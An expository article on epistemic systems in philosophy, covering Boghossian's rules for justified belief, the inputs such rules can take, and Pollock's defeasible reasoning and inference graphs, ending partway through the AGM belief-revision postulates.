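# Epistemic systems: rules from observation to justified belief, and the gap between ideal and practice

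## What an epistemic system is

In epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, an epistemic system is a set of rules that determine which beliefs are justified given which evidence. Such rules cover, for instance, what a person may believe after seeing a dog in the garden or hearing two witnesses contradict each other. People seem to rely on these rules all the time, mostly without stating them. Philosophers have tried to write them down, find out whether some sets of rules are better than others, and work out what a reasoner with unlimited time, memory and accuracy would believe by applying them. Actual reasoners lack these advantages, and their beliefs differ from those the best rules would yield.

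### Beliefs, evidence and justification

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "there is snow on the road". To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists several ways to model what a person believes, and two matter most here. The first lists the propositions the person believes outright, in the everyday sense of "I think I switched off the gas". The second assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1, called the person's credence, or degree of belief. A credence of 1 is certainty that the proposition is true, and 0 is certainty that it is false. Someone who has considered a proposition and neither believes nor disbelieves it suspends judgment. A belief state is the collection of all such attitudes a person has at one time.

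Evidence is whatever bears on the truth of a proposition, including how things look, what a person remembers, what others report, and what the person already believes with good reason. Justification is harder to define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes it as the right standing of a person's beliefs with respect to knowledge, and one prominent account equates it with having a good reason. Someone who believes that the sky is blue only because they read it in a horoscope has a true belief but no justification, which they could get by looking at the sky. Justified beliefs can also be false. A physicist in the late 1700s had excellent reasons to accept Newton's physics, which Einstein later showed to be wrong.

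A person can also have good evidence and ignore it. Suppose Tom has read an official notice that his train is not running, but believes it only because he dreamed it. Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, splits the justification of a belief into two conditions: the evidence must justify the proposition, and the believer must base the belief on that evidence. Tom's evidence meets the first condition, but his belief is unjustified because he bases it on the dream.

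### Boghossian's definition and three sample rules

The standard definition of an epistemic system comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*. He starts from a familiar picture: people want to believe what is true, they have to work out what is true from the evidence, and they do so by relying on general rules. Those rules, taken together, make up their epistemic system, which represents their conception of how it would be most rational to form beliefs in different circumstances. He gives three examples, here in paraphrase:

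- **Observation.** If it visually seems to you that something is so, you may believe that it is so, unless something counts against it.
- **Induction.** If you have observed enough things of one kind and they have all had a certain feature, you may believe that everything of that kind has it, unless something counts against it. The rule covers only suitable kinds and features.
- **Modus Ponens.** If you may believe one proposition, and you may also believe that if it is true then a second one is true, you may believe the second.

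All three rules permit beliefs without requiring them. Boghossian compares them to the chess rule that lets a player castle in certain positions, and contrasts them with the rule that White must move first. A player who could castle but moves a pawn instead breaks no rule, and neither does a person who sees a dog but forms no belief about it. Other philosophers state the rules more strictly. Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, examines a version of the perception rule that requires people to believe what they perceive to be so, but he concludes that no simple rule of this sort holds without exception.

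Boghossian finds it surprisingly hard to say what kind of thing a rule is. An instruction ("in this situation, believe that") cannot easily express a permission, because an instruction always requires something. A statement about what a person may believe can express a permission, but it has another problem. Read as a statement, Observation makes a visual appearance sufficient for permission to believe. On the view that belief is rule-following, the person must also have reached the belief by following Observation. If this is a further necessary condition, the appearance is not sufficient, and Observation is false as it stands. Rewriting the rule does not help, because the person would still have to follow the new rule in addition to meeting the conditions it states.

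The case of Tom and his train suggests a solution. Observation could specify only when evidence supports a proposition, and following Observation could be what it takes to base a belief on that evidence. The two conditions would then concern different questions. The term "epistemic rule" allows both readings, since it covers any general instruction or norm that links a type of evidential situation to a permitted or required belief state.

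### Generation and transmission

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian classifies epistemic rules in two ways, as Kusch recounts in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*. A generation rule yields a justified belief from something that is not a belief, as Observation does from a visual experience. A transmission rule yields a justified belief from beliefs that are already justified. Modus Ponens is an example, since it starts from propositions that the person may already believe. Boghossian also calls a rule fundamental if its correctness does not follow from the correctness of other rules, and derived if it does. His examples, simplified, cover all four combinations.

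| | Fundamental | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation** | If something looks to be so, and conditions are suitable, belief in it is justified unless something counts against it. | If there looks to be a dog in front of you, and conditions are suitable, belief that there is one is justified unless something counts against it. |
| **Transmission** | If a belief is justified and fairly obviously entails a second proposition, belief in the second is justified. | If you justifiably believe that it will rain tomorrow, and that rain will make the streets wet, belief that the streets will be wet is justified. |

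A system with only transmission rules could never produce a first justified belief, because each justified belief would need an earlier one. Generation rules supply those first beliefs, and they also fit how perception seems to work. Pollock, in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, points out that people looking around a room form many beliefs about the furniture and hardly any about how the furniture looks to them. They go straight from the experience to a belief about the world.

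The distinction between fundamental and derived rules matters when two people seem to reason by different systems. Cardinal Bellarmine, who warned Galileo against promoting the Copernican theory, treated the Bible as evidence about the heavens. Boghossian denies that this made his system fundamentally different from Galileo's. Bellarmine read the Bible with his eyes, expected its text to be the same the next day, and deduced consequences from it, so he already used observation, induction and deduction. His rule about scripture could then be a derived rule, based on ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. Kusch is not convinced that every religious rule reduces in this way. He points to people who believe they perceive God directly, and whose rule for trusting such experiences may be as basic to them as Observation is to everyone else. There is a separate dispute about whether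 anything could show that one fundamental system is the correct one.

### From a sight to a conclusion

An ordinary morning is enough to put the rules to work. Anna looks out of her window at seven.

1. It looks to her as if snow is lying on the road. Observation permits her to believe that snow is lying on the road.
2. The bus has come late on every snowy morning she remembers, and there have been many. Induction permits her to believe that it always comes late in snow, and so that if there is snow today, it will be late today. By Modus Ponens she may conclude that the bus will be late.
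3. She knows the timetable, and justifiably believes that if the bus is late she will miss the start of her eight o'clock class. A second use of Modus Ponens permits her to believe that she will miss the start of the class.

Anna's final belief is two inferences away from anything she has seen. Only the first step uses a generation rule on the spot, although her memories of earlier mornings also go back to observations. Then she learns by e-mail that the teacher has cancelled the class. She has to give up the belief that she will miss the start, but she can keep her beliefs about the snow and the bus. Skipper uses a cancelled class in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat* to make a further point that also holds for Anna. The e-mail does not show that she was irrational before it came, because the evidence she had then supported her belief.

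### The system as a function

Anna could not have settled what to believe by applying a single rule once the e-mail was in. Rules can conflict even in simpler cases. In one of Bradley's examples, a table looks red but someone tells you that it is blue, so perception and testimony support different beliefs. In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane makes the general point that a rule taken alone gives only a provisional verdict. The final verdict comes from balancing all the provisional ones, so it depends on all the rules in the system. If the inductive case against something a person sees is strong enough, she can dismiss it as an illusion, but a clear enough observation can also overturn an inductive case.

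Skipper's notation captures this. Let *s* stand for a reasoner's total evidential situation, which includes everything about her circumstances that bears on what she may believe. The system is then a function *R* that assigns to each situation *s* a set of belief states, *R*(*s*), containing every state she may be in. Two definitions follow:

- The system permits an attitude in *s* if the attitude belongs to at least one belief state in *R*(*s*).
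- The system requires an attitude in *s* if the attitude belongs to every belief state in *R*(*s*).

Suppose that before the e-mail *R*(*s*) contains two states. Anna believes in both that there is snow, but in one she also believes that the bus will be late, and in the other she suspends judgment about the bus. The system then requires her to believe that there is snow, and permits her either to believe that the bus will be late or to suspend judgment. Some philosophers think that *R*(*s*) always has exactly one member, so that evidence never leaves a choice like this. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that it sometimes does, and that palaeontologists with the same evidence about what killed the dinosaurs can reasonably disagree. She treats a person's standards as a function from bodies of evidence to belief states, and holds that more than one such function can be reasonable.

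The function covers endlessly many situations, so nobody could write it out as a table. Rules can specify it compactly, but Boghossian's three rules leave most of it unspecified. They don't settle how many observations Induction requires, which conditions make eyesight untrustworthy, or how much testimony counts against a clear view. MacFarlane argues that the answers depend on facts about the world. One or two observations may be enough when a sample is known to be uniform, and experiments on how much people fail to notice have changed what it is reasonable to trust in vision. Rules general enough to know by reflection alone tend to be too vague to determine what to believe in a particular case. Boghossian's rules are therefore best read as the outline of a system.

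### Comparison with a formal system in logic

Logicians also work with systems of rules. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting formulas, and inference rules, which allow steps from some formulas to others. A theorem is any formula reachable from the axioms by those steps. If the axioms are "P" and "if P then Q", and modus ponens is one of the inference rules, then "Q" is a theorem. Anna's reasoning that morning has a similar structure. What she sees and remembers corresponds to the axioms, the epistemic rules to the inference rules, and her conclusion about the class to a theorem. Both kinds of rules are general and apply to their inputs whatever the subject matter.

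An epistemic system differs from a system of standard logic in that new evidence can remove conclusions, as the e-mail did for Anna. In standard logic, adding an axiom can only add theorems. "Q" stays a theorem however many axioms join the first two, even if a new one contradicts it. Evidence also keeps coming, whereas a logician fixes the axioms at the start, and changing them makes a different system.

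A valid proof carries truth from its axioms to its conclusion however many steps it has, but justification can gradually disappear over a long chain of inferences. In MacFarlane's example of a large lottery, a person can be well justified in believing of each ticket that it will lose. Simple deductions then combine these beliefs into the belief that no ticket will win, which is plainly unjustified.

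The axioms and inference rules of a formal system determine which formulas are theorems, whether or not anyone writes the proofs. The rules of an epistemic system likewise determine which beliefs are permitted, but they don't ensure that anyone holds those beliefs. Anna could have seen the snow, thought about breakfast, and never formed a view about the bus. Forming a permitted belief takes reasoning, which requires time and effort.

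### Ideal, endorsed and implemented rules

Boghossian observes that people could have used different rules, and that this raises the question of whether theirs are the right ones. Besides the rules people use and the right rules, it helps to distinguish a third set, because people also have opinions about how they reason. The ideal rules are the ones a reasoner with no limits on time, memory or accuracy ought to follow. The endorsed rules are the ones a reasoner says or thinks it ought to follow. The implemented rules describe how the reasoner actually forms beliefs, apart from slips.

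All three can differ in one person. Skipper describes a mother, Mary, who believes that her son is a brilliant pianist and then reads a study showing that most parents overestimate their children. Mary is unbiased, but intuitively she should still lower her opinion of his playing, because she now has strong reason to suspect that she is biased. Some philosophers reject that verdict, but the next example assumes it is right. David is a biased parent who has read the same study. He teaches the piano, and his daughter is one of his pupils. One afternoon his daughter and another pupil play equally well.

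David's endorsed rule is to judge every pupil by the sound alone, so by his own standard he should rate the two players equally. His implemented rule is to blame nerves for his daughter's wrong notes but count the other pupil's against her, which leaves him more confident in his daughter's talent. The ideal rules take account of the study as well as the sound, and would leave him less confident about his daughter than about the other pupil, at least until someone impartial had heard her play.

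If David confuses two recordings and praises the wrong child, he is still following the same rule but has misapplied it. Boghossian points out that a person can follow a rule and still fail to conform to it, either by misjudging the situation or by making a mistake in the response. It is hard to explain what makes it true that someone follows one rule rather than another that fits the same behaviour.

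Pollock's account of the mind helps explain why people misdescribe their own rules. He distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from "quick and inflexible" modules, built-in processes that produce beliefs fast by assuming that the environment is normal. One module predicts where a ball will land, assuming that nothing will get in its way. Pollock thinks that such modules also carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference. A person can notice the belief a module produces but cannot observe how the module arrived at it. They can use reasoning to check the belief and reject it, but only where they have a reason to look. David has never compared how he treats his daughter's mistakes with how he treats other children's, so he sincerely reports a rule that he does not use.

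If David did make the comparison, and kept his high opinion while admitting that he should not hold it, he would be in a stranger state. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing something that one thinks one should not believe, and many of them think it is never rational. David's actual state is milder and surely more common, since he does not know that he is breaking his own rule.

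Philosophers disagree about whether David's mistake in endorsing a rule that differs from the ideal one is itself irrational. Suppose he took his standard from admired teachers, who assured him that a trained ear is immune to parental bias. Michael Titelbaum holds that the mistake is still irrational. As Bradley explains this view, everyone has a justification for the truth about what rationality requires, and no evidence from experience can outweigh it. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against this thesis and notes the opposing platitude that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken. Bradley also rejects Titelbaum's view. The correct rules are difficult to formulate and able philosophers disagree about them, so it would be odd if no testimony or argument could ever make it reasonable to doubt one. Bradley's position seems more plausible, and it allows that David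 could be wrong about the ideal rules without being unreasonable.

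## What a rule takes in and what it returns

The function *R* assigns permitted belief states to a reasoner's evidential situation, but not every fact can be part of that situation. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman gives the example of a rule that tells people to believe any proposition that is true. This rule is a function, and a person who conformed to it would never believe anything false, but nobody could use it because they would first have to know which propositions are true. Philosophers therefore look for inputs that a reasoner can respond to. The main candidates are her experiences, her beliefs about those experiences, her other beliefs, the things she knows, and the reliability of her ways of forming beliefs.

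### Beliefs as the only inputs

Many epistemologists have assumed that only beliefs can be inputs. Pollock calls this the doxastic assumption in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* and thinks they often made it without noticing. The reason for it is that a person deciding what to believe seems able to take account of something only if she has a belief about it.

Some theories that make this assumption are foundations theories, which hold that all other justified beliefs rest on basic beliefs, and that basic beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Ordinary perceptual beliefs are poor candidates for basic beliefs, since someone who thinks she sees an aeroplane may be looking at an eagle. Foundations theorists traditionally chose appearance beliefs, which are about how things look, sound or feel to the believer. On this view, Anna would first believe that it looks to her as if snow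 is lying on the road, and then infer that it is. Observation would become a transmission rule that starts from a belief about her experience.

Pollock argues that appearance beliefs are unsuitable as basic beliefs too. A basic belief must at least be justified whenever the believer has no reason to think she should not hold it. Most people think that shadows on snow are grey, but landscape painters learn that they are blue. Suppose someone asks a man how a particular shadow on snow looks to him. He answers "grey" without paying attention, because he thinks all such shadows are grey, and so he is wrong about his own experience. If he also had no good reason for the general belief, his belief about how this shadow looks is unjustified, even though he has no reason to doubt it. A foundations theorist could reply that appearance beliefs are basic only when they come from the experience. Pollock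 agrees that those beliefs are justified, but the reply is incompatible with the doxastic assumption, because the experience then helps determine what is justified.

People also form too few appearance beliefs to support everything they believe about the world. One reply is that they hold such beliefs without thinking about them. Pollock answers that beliefs a person isn't currently thinking about cannot play an active part in cognition. That seems too strong, since people constantly rely on stored beliefs of this kind. But someone who would form an appearance belief if asked has not necessarily stored one already, so most perceptual beliefs would still lack support. Pollock's conclusion is only about human beings. He sees no reason why another kind of reasoner could not work as foundations theories describe, although it would use limited resources on beliefs it rarely needed.

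Coherence theories also accept the doxastic assumption, but give no beliefs a special status. In one version, every belief is justified until the believer has a reason against it. Pollock's counterexample is Jones, who suddenly finds himself believing that 312,642 redheads live in New Zealand. Jones knows too little about New Zealand to have a reason against this, but he is still not justified. A stricter version requires every belief to have another belief supporting it, but it cannot account for perception. When someone looks at a book and judges that it is red, that judgment may be the first belief the experience produces, so no earlier belief can support it. In a third version, a belief is supported by how well it fits with everything else the person believes. Pollock objects that no reasoner could check this.

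Coherence is a more plausible account of beliefs that a person already has. Wedgwood (2011), in *Justified inference*, gives the example of his belief that Hume was born in 1711. He has long forgotten how he learned the date, and he keeps the belief because he already held it and it fits with his other beliefs. He therefore proposes a coherence theory for lasting beliefs and something closer to a foundations theory for the formation of new ones, which is what perception mostly concerns.

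### Experiences as inputs

Pollock's own view is direct realism, on which an experience can justify a belief about the world without any belief about the experience. He supports it with a regress argument. Suppose a person could take account of something only by having a belief about it. To reason from her belief that there is snow, she would need a belief that she has that belief. To use this second belief she would need a third, and so on, so she could never start. People must therefore be able to use some mental states without having beliefs about them. They can use beliefs this way because reasoning has direct access to them, much as a computer program has to the items in a database. Experiences and apparent memories are also internal states, so rules can also take them as inputs directly.

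The regress refutes the doxastic assumption, but it does not by itself show that experiences justify anything. Pollock argues by elimination that they do, because a perceptual belief needs justification, no other belief provides it, and the experience is the obvious remaining source. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether experiences are evidence. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) explains that some treat an experience much like a premise, while others treat it as a basis for belief that is not evidence.

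### Knowledge or mere belief

Anna concluded that she would miss the start of her class partly because she knew the timetable. The relevant input could be her knowledge, or it could be just her belief. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must know a proposition, rationally believe it, or merely believe it to have it as evidence. (For credences there is a further question of whether she must be certain of it.)

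In *Internalism Re-explained*, Wedgwood compares two possible lives in which a person has exactly the same experiences and apparent memories, and reasons in the same way. In one, an evil demon makes most of her experiences misleading. She knows very little about her surroundings in that life, but she seems just as rational as in the other. If that is right, rationality cannot depend on what a person knows about the outside world.

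Wedgwood explains this by claiming that facts about what is rational must be able to guide thinking without any intermediate reasoning. The inputs must then be the immediate psychological causes of new beliefs. Anna would have drawn the same conclusion from her belief about the timetable even if the timetable had changed overnight and the belief had been false, so the fact that she knows the timetable adds nothing to the immediate explanation of her conclusion. Wedgwood compares this to a door that opens when someone draws any triangle on a keypad. If she draws an equilateral triangle with three-inch sides, the best explanation of why the door opened is still that she drew a triangle.

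Timothy Williamson has argued that knowledge sometimes explains more than belief does. His example is a burglar who ransacks a house all night because he knows there is a diamond in it. Wedgwood replies that the burglar's knowledge explains a long interaction with the world, not how a belief is formed at one moment. The reply is reasonable, but Wedgwood's argument is about what causes a new belief, and what causes a belief need not justify it. Tom's dream-based belief about his train could cause further beliefs as easily as a justified one, but it would not justify them.

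Transmission rules such as Modus Ponens therefore start from beliefs that are already justified. Goldman argues that a theory of justification can use the word "justified" in some of its rules without being circular, as long as other rules assign that status without using the word. Generation rules can do this because they start from states such as visual experiences.

### Reliability and the difference between guiding and evaluating

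The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* defines internalism as the view that only factors internal to a person determine whether her beliefs are justified. Externalists think other factors matter too. The best known is reliability, the tendency of a way of forming beliefs to produce true ones. Pollock denies that reliability can be an input to a rule, because a person can respond to her belief that her eyesight is reliable but not to its actual reliability. If Anna's eyesight worsened without her noticing any sign of it, she would go on reasoning as before.

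Wedgwood agrees that the inputs are internal, but criticises an argument that Pollock published with Joseph Cruz. Pollock and Cruz claim that nobody can follow a recommendation to reason reliably, because people can respond to facts about reliability only once they have learned them. By the same logic, nobody could follow an instruction to add salt when the water boils, since a cook can respond to the boiling only once she has learned of it, yet cooks do follow such instructions. However, the boiling guides the cook through her belief that the water is boiling, and reliability too could guide a person only through her mental states. Pollock's conclusion therefore still follows if, as Wedgwood requires, the inputs must guide a person directly.

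Goldman defends reliability by distinguishing principles that evaluate beliefs from principles that guide people in forming them. Ethics has a similar distinction. According to one utilitarian principle, an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. This could be the correct standard even though people often cannot tell which act meets it. To make decisions, they need another principle, such as choosing the act with the greatest expected happiness. Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if reliable processes produced it is also a standard for evaluating beliefs, and he agrees that people could not use it to decide what to believe. Reliability may also make one set of rules better than another, but that is a separate issue from what the rules take in.

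Goldman's defence works because Pollock's argument is only about guidance. It also fits Schafer's (2014) argument, in *Doxastic planning and epistemic internalism*, that judgments whose role is to regulate how people form beliefs should behave as internalists predict.

Goldman allows a condition as an input to a guiding rule only if a person who asks herself whether it holds will believe that it does exactly when it does. This excludes the causal history of a belief, because people forget it, and logical implication, because people often cannot tell what follows from what. A rule to believe everything one's justified beliefs imply therefore cannot be a guiding rule. Even Boghossian's version, which is restricted to fairly obvious entailments, may fail the test.

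Goldman finds it plausible that current mental states meet the condition, but the blue shadows are a counterexample, because the man asks himself how the shadow looks and gets the answer wrong. Pollock's weaker condition requires only that reasoning be able to respond to the state, whether or not the person can report it correctly. Wedgwood adds that requiring access to every relevant fact leads to a regress. If a reason counts only when the person can know by reflection that she has it, then her ability to know this is also relevant, so she must be able to know about that ability, and so on. Pollock's condition seems better because it allows experiences as inputs and avoids the regress.

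### Competence

Two people who hear the same sound may be justified in drawing different conclusions from it. In one of Kearl's examples, two birdwatchers hear a song that both recognise as sounding like a predatory bird's. Neil, a novice, infers that it comes from a predatory bird. Ed, an expert, infers only that it comes from either a predatory bird or a mimic. Both inferences seem reasonable. The example raises a problem for evidentialism about inference, the view that a person's evidence alone determines which inferences are justified for her.

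Evidentialists can answer that Ed has more evidence, because he knows that mimics also make this sound. Kearl accepts this answer for much acquired expertise, but not for basic abilities such as generalising from observed cases. Suppose Larry sees 99 black balls drawn from an urn of 100 and infers that the last ball is black. An evidentialist might say that his ability to make this inference consists in a further belief that his observations make the conclusion probable. But Larry would also need the ability to reason from that belief to the conclusion, which would require yet another belief. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in an 1895 dialogue, in which Achilles keeps adding premises to try to get the Tortoise to accept a conclusion.

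Kearl also describes Moe, whose trusted colleagues have wrongly convinced him that the 99 draws do not make a black ball probable. Moe still infers that the last ball is black. Kearl thinks this inference has something in its favour, although he admits it falls short of the ideal. Other philosophers could reasonably call Moe irrational for going against his own view of the evidence. The regress is a stronger objection because it does not depend on how we judge Moe.

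Evidentialists could also count the ability as evidence, along with everything else in a person's mind. Kearl replies that evidence changes how well supported a conclusion is, and being able to generalise does not. In his view, competence guides inference without being evidence. If he is right, the situation *s* has to include a person's basic abilities as well as her evidence. This would matter less for the ideal rules, since a reasoner without limits would presumably have all the basic abilities.

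### Belief, suspension and having no attitude

Boghossian's sample rules return permissions, and Wedgwood also uses "justified" to mean permissible. But a permission can amount to a requirement if a person cannot avoid taking some attitude to a proposition and belief is the only attitude the rules permit. If Anna is looking at snow on the road and a neighbour asks whether there is any, she ought to believe that there is. If the question never arises, she may have no attitude to it. Wedgwood considers such gaps perfectly rational, and cites Gilbert Harman's point that people should avoid cluttering their minds with unnecessary beliefs. So some states in *R*(*s*) may include no attitude to whether there is snow, but every state that does include one includes the belief that there is.

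Suspending judgment requires considering the question, so it differs from such a gap. Goldman also warns against equating suspension with a credence of 0.5. Someone with that credence treats the proposition as exactly as likely as its negation, which is a definite view.

### Commands or statements

In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian considers several ways to express a permission as a command, even though commands always require something. Gideon Rosen suggested commanding people who have certain evidence either to believe a proposition or to suspend judgment about it. But this would require them to consider the proposition, and a permission does not. If "suspend judgment" meant only "do not believe", no one could disobey the command. Boghossian also considers the command either to believe the proposition on the basis of the evidence or to do nothing on that basis. A person who did not believe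 the proposition but scratched her nose on the basis of the evidence would disobey this command without violating any permission.

Boghossian finds Allan Gibbard's proposal the most promising. On this proposal, to accept that a player may castle is to reject the command "don't castle". But this leaves unexplained what rejecting a command is. Commands also don't show what kind of rule they express. For example, "If your doctor is confident, believe that you will recover" could be advice about evidence or about peace of mind. A statement can specify that the belief is epistemically permitted.

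If Observation is read as a statement, however, it is false because it leaves out the requirement to follow the rule. People would then have to follow false rules to reach justified beliefs. Commands avoid this problem because they cannot be false. Boghossian mentions a possible repair in which the rule refers to itself, so that if something looks to be so, a belief held on the basis of this very rule is permitted. He thinks this is worth exploring but distrusts self-referential devices. It seems simpler to separate what the rule states from what it takes to follow it, as the case of Tom suggested.

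One of Boghossian's own examples supports this separation. Nora has a hunch that the next number at roulette will be 36, and bets all her money on it. She need not be following any rule, but her belief is irrational because she has no good evidence for it. A rule can therefore apply to a belief, as Goldman's evaluative principles do, even if the person didn't form the belief by following that rule.

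Following a rule takmore than ending up with a belief that it permits. Wedgwood imagines a woman whose brain a neuroscientist has manipulated so that she believes whatever she considers. If she happens to consider a simple logical truth, she will form a belief that is rational for her to form, but only by luck. To be guided by what is rational, she would need a general disposition to respond to situations of a certain kind with beliefs that are rational in those situations. Anna can have such a disposition towards what she sees without ever thinking of Observation, either as a statement or as a command.

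## Rules for belief that can be withdrawn

Observation, Induction and Modus Ponens all permit a person to add beliefs. But people also give up beliefs through reasoning, and none of the three rules covers this. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to write rules that do, and even simple examples need fairly complicated ones.

### Implication and inference

Ben believes that his neighbour is in Spain this week. Then he looks out of the window and sees a man mowing the lawn next door, whom he believes to be his neighbour. The two beliefs cannot both be true, because his neighbour would have to be in two places at once, but logic does not determine which one Ben should give up. If he can see the man's face clearly, he should probably stop believing that his neighbour is in Spain.

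Harman (1984) uses this kind of case to distinguish reasoning from proof. A proof adds conclusions to its premises and never removes a premise, while reasoning changes a person's view and often involves giving up beliefs. The textbook rule of modus ponens is therefore about which propositions follow from which. Boghossian's rule of the same name is about belief, and it applies only while the premises stay justified, a justification that an absurd conclusion can remove.

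An older tradition held that logic governs thought directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* reports that the logician Gottlob Frege classed logic with ethics, as a science of how people ought to think. Harman's argument leaves a gap between logic and reasoning, and philosophers have looked for what MacFarlane calls a "bridge principle", a general link between entailment and norms of reasoning. Steinberger's *Consequence and Normative Guidance* argues that such a principle can be found.

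The rule "Believe everything your beliefs entail" fails because it would make Ben believe an absurdity, and it also faces Harman's worry about clutter. "Never hold inconsistent beliefs" is better but still too strict. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* describes an investigator who cannot yet answer a difficulty for her theory. She may reasonably keep all her beliefs for now, even if they contradict each other, provided that she draws no conclusions from the contradiction. Harman's *Change in View* proposes a weaker rule, that if a person's beliefs immediately imply a proposition, that can be a reason to believe it. Other considerations can override such a reason, so Harman's principle needs an account of how reasons lose their force.

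### Reasons and defeaters

Boghossian's rules end with "unless something counts against it", and Pollock's work specifies what can count against a belief. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he calls a reason defeasible if further information can make its conclusion unjustified without casting doubt on the premises. A biologist who has seen many white swans has a defeasible reason to believe that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan, she must give up the generalisation, but she can still believe that the earlier swans were white. By contrast, anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction must also reject a premise.

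Information that removes the support a reason would otherwise give is a defeater. Pollock distinguishes two kinds:

- A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to deny the conclusion. The black swan is one, and so is an ornithologist's remark that some swans are not white.
- An **undercutting defeater** is a reason to doubt that the premises indicate the truth of the conclusion in the present circumstances. If something looks red, but red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a good guide to its colour.

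Red things look red in red light too, so the light is not evidence that the thing has some other colour. Someone who learns about the light should stop believing that the thing is red, without concluding that it isn't. Rebutting also works in both directions, because a reason to believe that all swans are white is equally a reason against what the ornithologist said. Undercutting usually works in only one direction. For example, a cup looking red is not evidence about whether people who talk about lamps are reliable.

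### A cup on a shelf

Suppose Anna sees a cup in a shop, and it looks red. An assistant tells her that red lamps are lighting the shelf. A little later the manager tells her that the assistant is new and was only guessing about the lamps. Anna now has three arguments:

1. The cup looks red, so it is red.
2. The assistant says that the lamps are red, so they are. Red lamps can make things look red when they are not, so the cup's appearance is no guide to its colour here.
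3. The manager says that the assistant was guessing, so he was. His remark is therefore no guide to the colour of the lamps.

The second argument undercuts the first, and the third undercuts the opening step of the second. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, represents such reasoning as a network called an inference graph. Each node of the graph is a starting point or a conclusion. Some links run from a node to the conclusions that Anna draws from it, and others run from a defeater to the node that it attacks. His basic procedure labels the nodes by three rules, given here in slightly simplified form:

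- A node is undefeated if nothing attacks it or any node on which it depends.
- A node is also undefeated if the nodes from which it directly follows are all undefeated and every node that attacks it is defeated.
- A node is defeated if any node from which it directly follows is defeated, or if an undefeated node attacks it.

Anna should believe the undefeated conclusions. The labels change as she learns more:

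| | After she sees the cup | After the assistant speaks | After the manager speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup looks red | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
| The cup is red | undefeated | **defeated** | undefeated |
| The lamps are red | – | undefeated | **defeated** |
| The cup's appearance is no guide to its colour | – | undefeated | **defeated** |
| The assistant was guessing | – | – | undefeated |

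The last column shows the order in which the procedure works. Nothing attacks the conclusion that the assistant was guessing, so that conclusion is undefeated. It defeats the conclusion that the lamps are red, which also defeats the claim about the cup's appearance, since that claim depends on the lamps being red. Only that claim attacked "the cup is red", so "the cup is red" becomes undefeated again.

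Anna has lost her reason to think that the lamps are red, and she is back where she was before the assistant spoke. She does not have to believe that they are white. The procedure requires her to check the lamps before she trusts her eyes only if she has another reason for caution, such as knowing that shops often use coloured lamps, though some people would want her to check anyway.

### Reasons that defeat each other

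The three rules cannot label every graph. Suppose Anna is in a windowless room. Jones tells her that it is raining, Smith tells her that it isn't, and she considers them equally reliable. Each conclusion attacks the other, so the procedure has no unattacked conclusion to start from.

Pollock's solution is to consider every labelling of the graph that obeys the rules. Here there are two, one in which "it is raining" is undefeated and "it is not raining" is defeated, and one in which the reverse holds. A conclusion counts as undefeated overall only if it is undefeated in every labelling. Neither conclusion meets this condition, so Anna should suspend judgment. Pollock calls this collective defeat.

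Some researchers in artificial intelligence preferred programs that choose a side at random, partly because an agent often has to do something. Pollock replies that these researchers confuse what to believe with what to do. If two picnic sites look equally good, choosing at random is sensible. But if the evidence for two diseases is equally strong, and treating the wrong one would make the patient much worse, a doctor may do best to treat neither. If she had picked one diagnosis at random and believed it, she could not tell that the evidence for the other was just as strong.

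Sometimes no complete labelling obeys the rules. Suppose Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robertson is unreliable, and Robertson says that Jones is unreliable. If Jones's accusation stands, Smith's fails, so Robertson's stands, so Jones's fails after all. Assuming that Jones's accusation fails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Pollock therefore allows labellings with gaps, as long as filling any of them would break a rule. None of the three accusations is then undefeated, which seems right and matches the result for four accusers in a circle, where complete labellings exist.

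A harder case for Pollock is one in which two conflicting arguments support the same conclusion. One witness says that a thief left town by train, and an equally reliable witness says that he left by bus. Both labellings support the conclusion that he left town, but through different arguments. Pollock requires a single argument that is undefeated in all labellings, so he would not let Anna conclude that the thief left. This is debatable, because neither witness has given her any reason to think that he stayed.

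People also give more weight to some reasons than to others. If Jones is much more reliable than Smith, Anna should believe Jones. In *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, Knoks models this by ranking the rules. A rule settles what to believe if it applies and no conflicting rule that also applies is at least as strong. In Bradley's case of the red-looking table that someone calls blue, a stronger rule for perception would support believing that the table is red, but if the rules were equally strong, neither would settle the matter. Knoks proves that this model is equivalent to part of another in which rules have no weights but list their exceptions, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to. Combining strengths along a chain of arguments is harder. Pollock published one account of it in 1995, later decided it was wrong, and said only that his 2002 replacement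 might be correct.

### Revising a whole set of beliefs

Logicians have also approached the problem from the other end, by asking what a person's beliefs should look like after a change, whatever reasoning led to it. The best-known theory of this kind is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It starts with a belief set *K*, which contains every logical consequence of its members. *K* + *A* is the result of simply adding the proposition *A* to *K*, along with everything that then follows. *K* \* *A* is the result of revising *K* to accommodate *A*, which may involve removing beliefs. There are six basic postulates:

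- **Closure.** *K* \* *A* contains all its own logical consequences.
- **Success.** *K* \* *A* contains *A*.
- **Inclusion.** *K* \* *A* contains nothing that is not in *K* + *A*.
- **Vacuity.** If *K* does not contain the negation of *A*, then *K* \* *A* contains everything in *K* + *A*.
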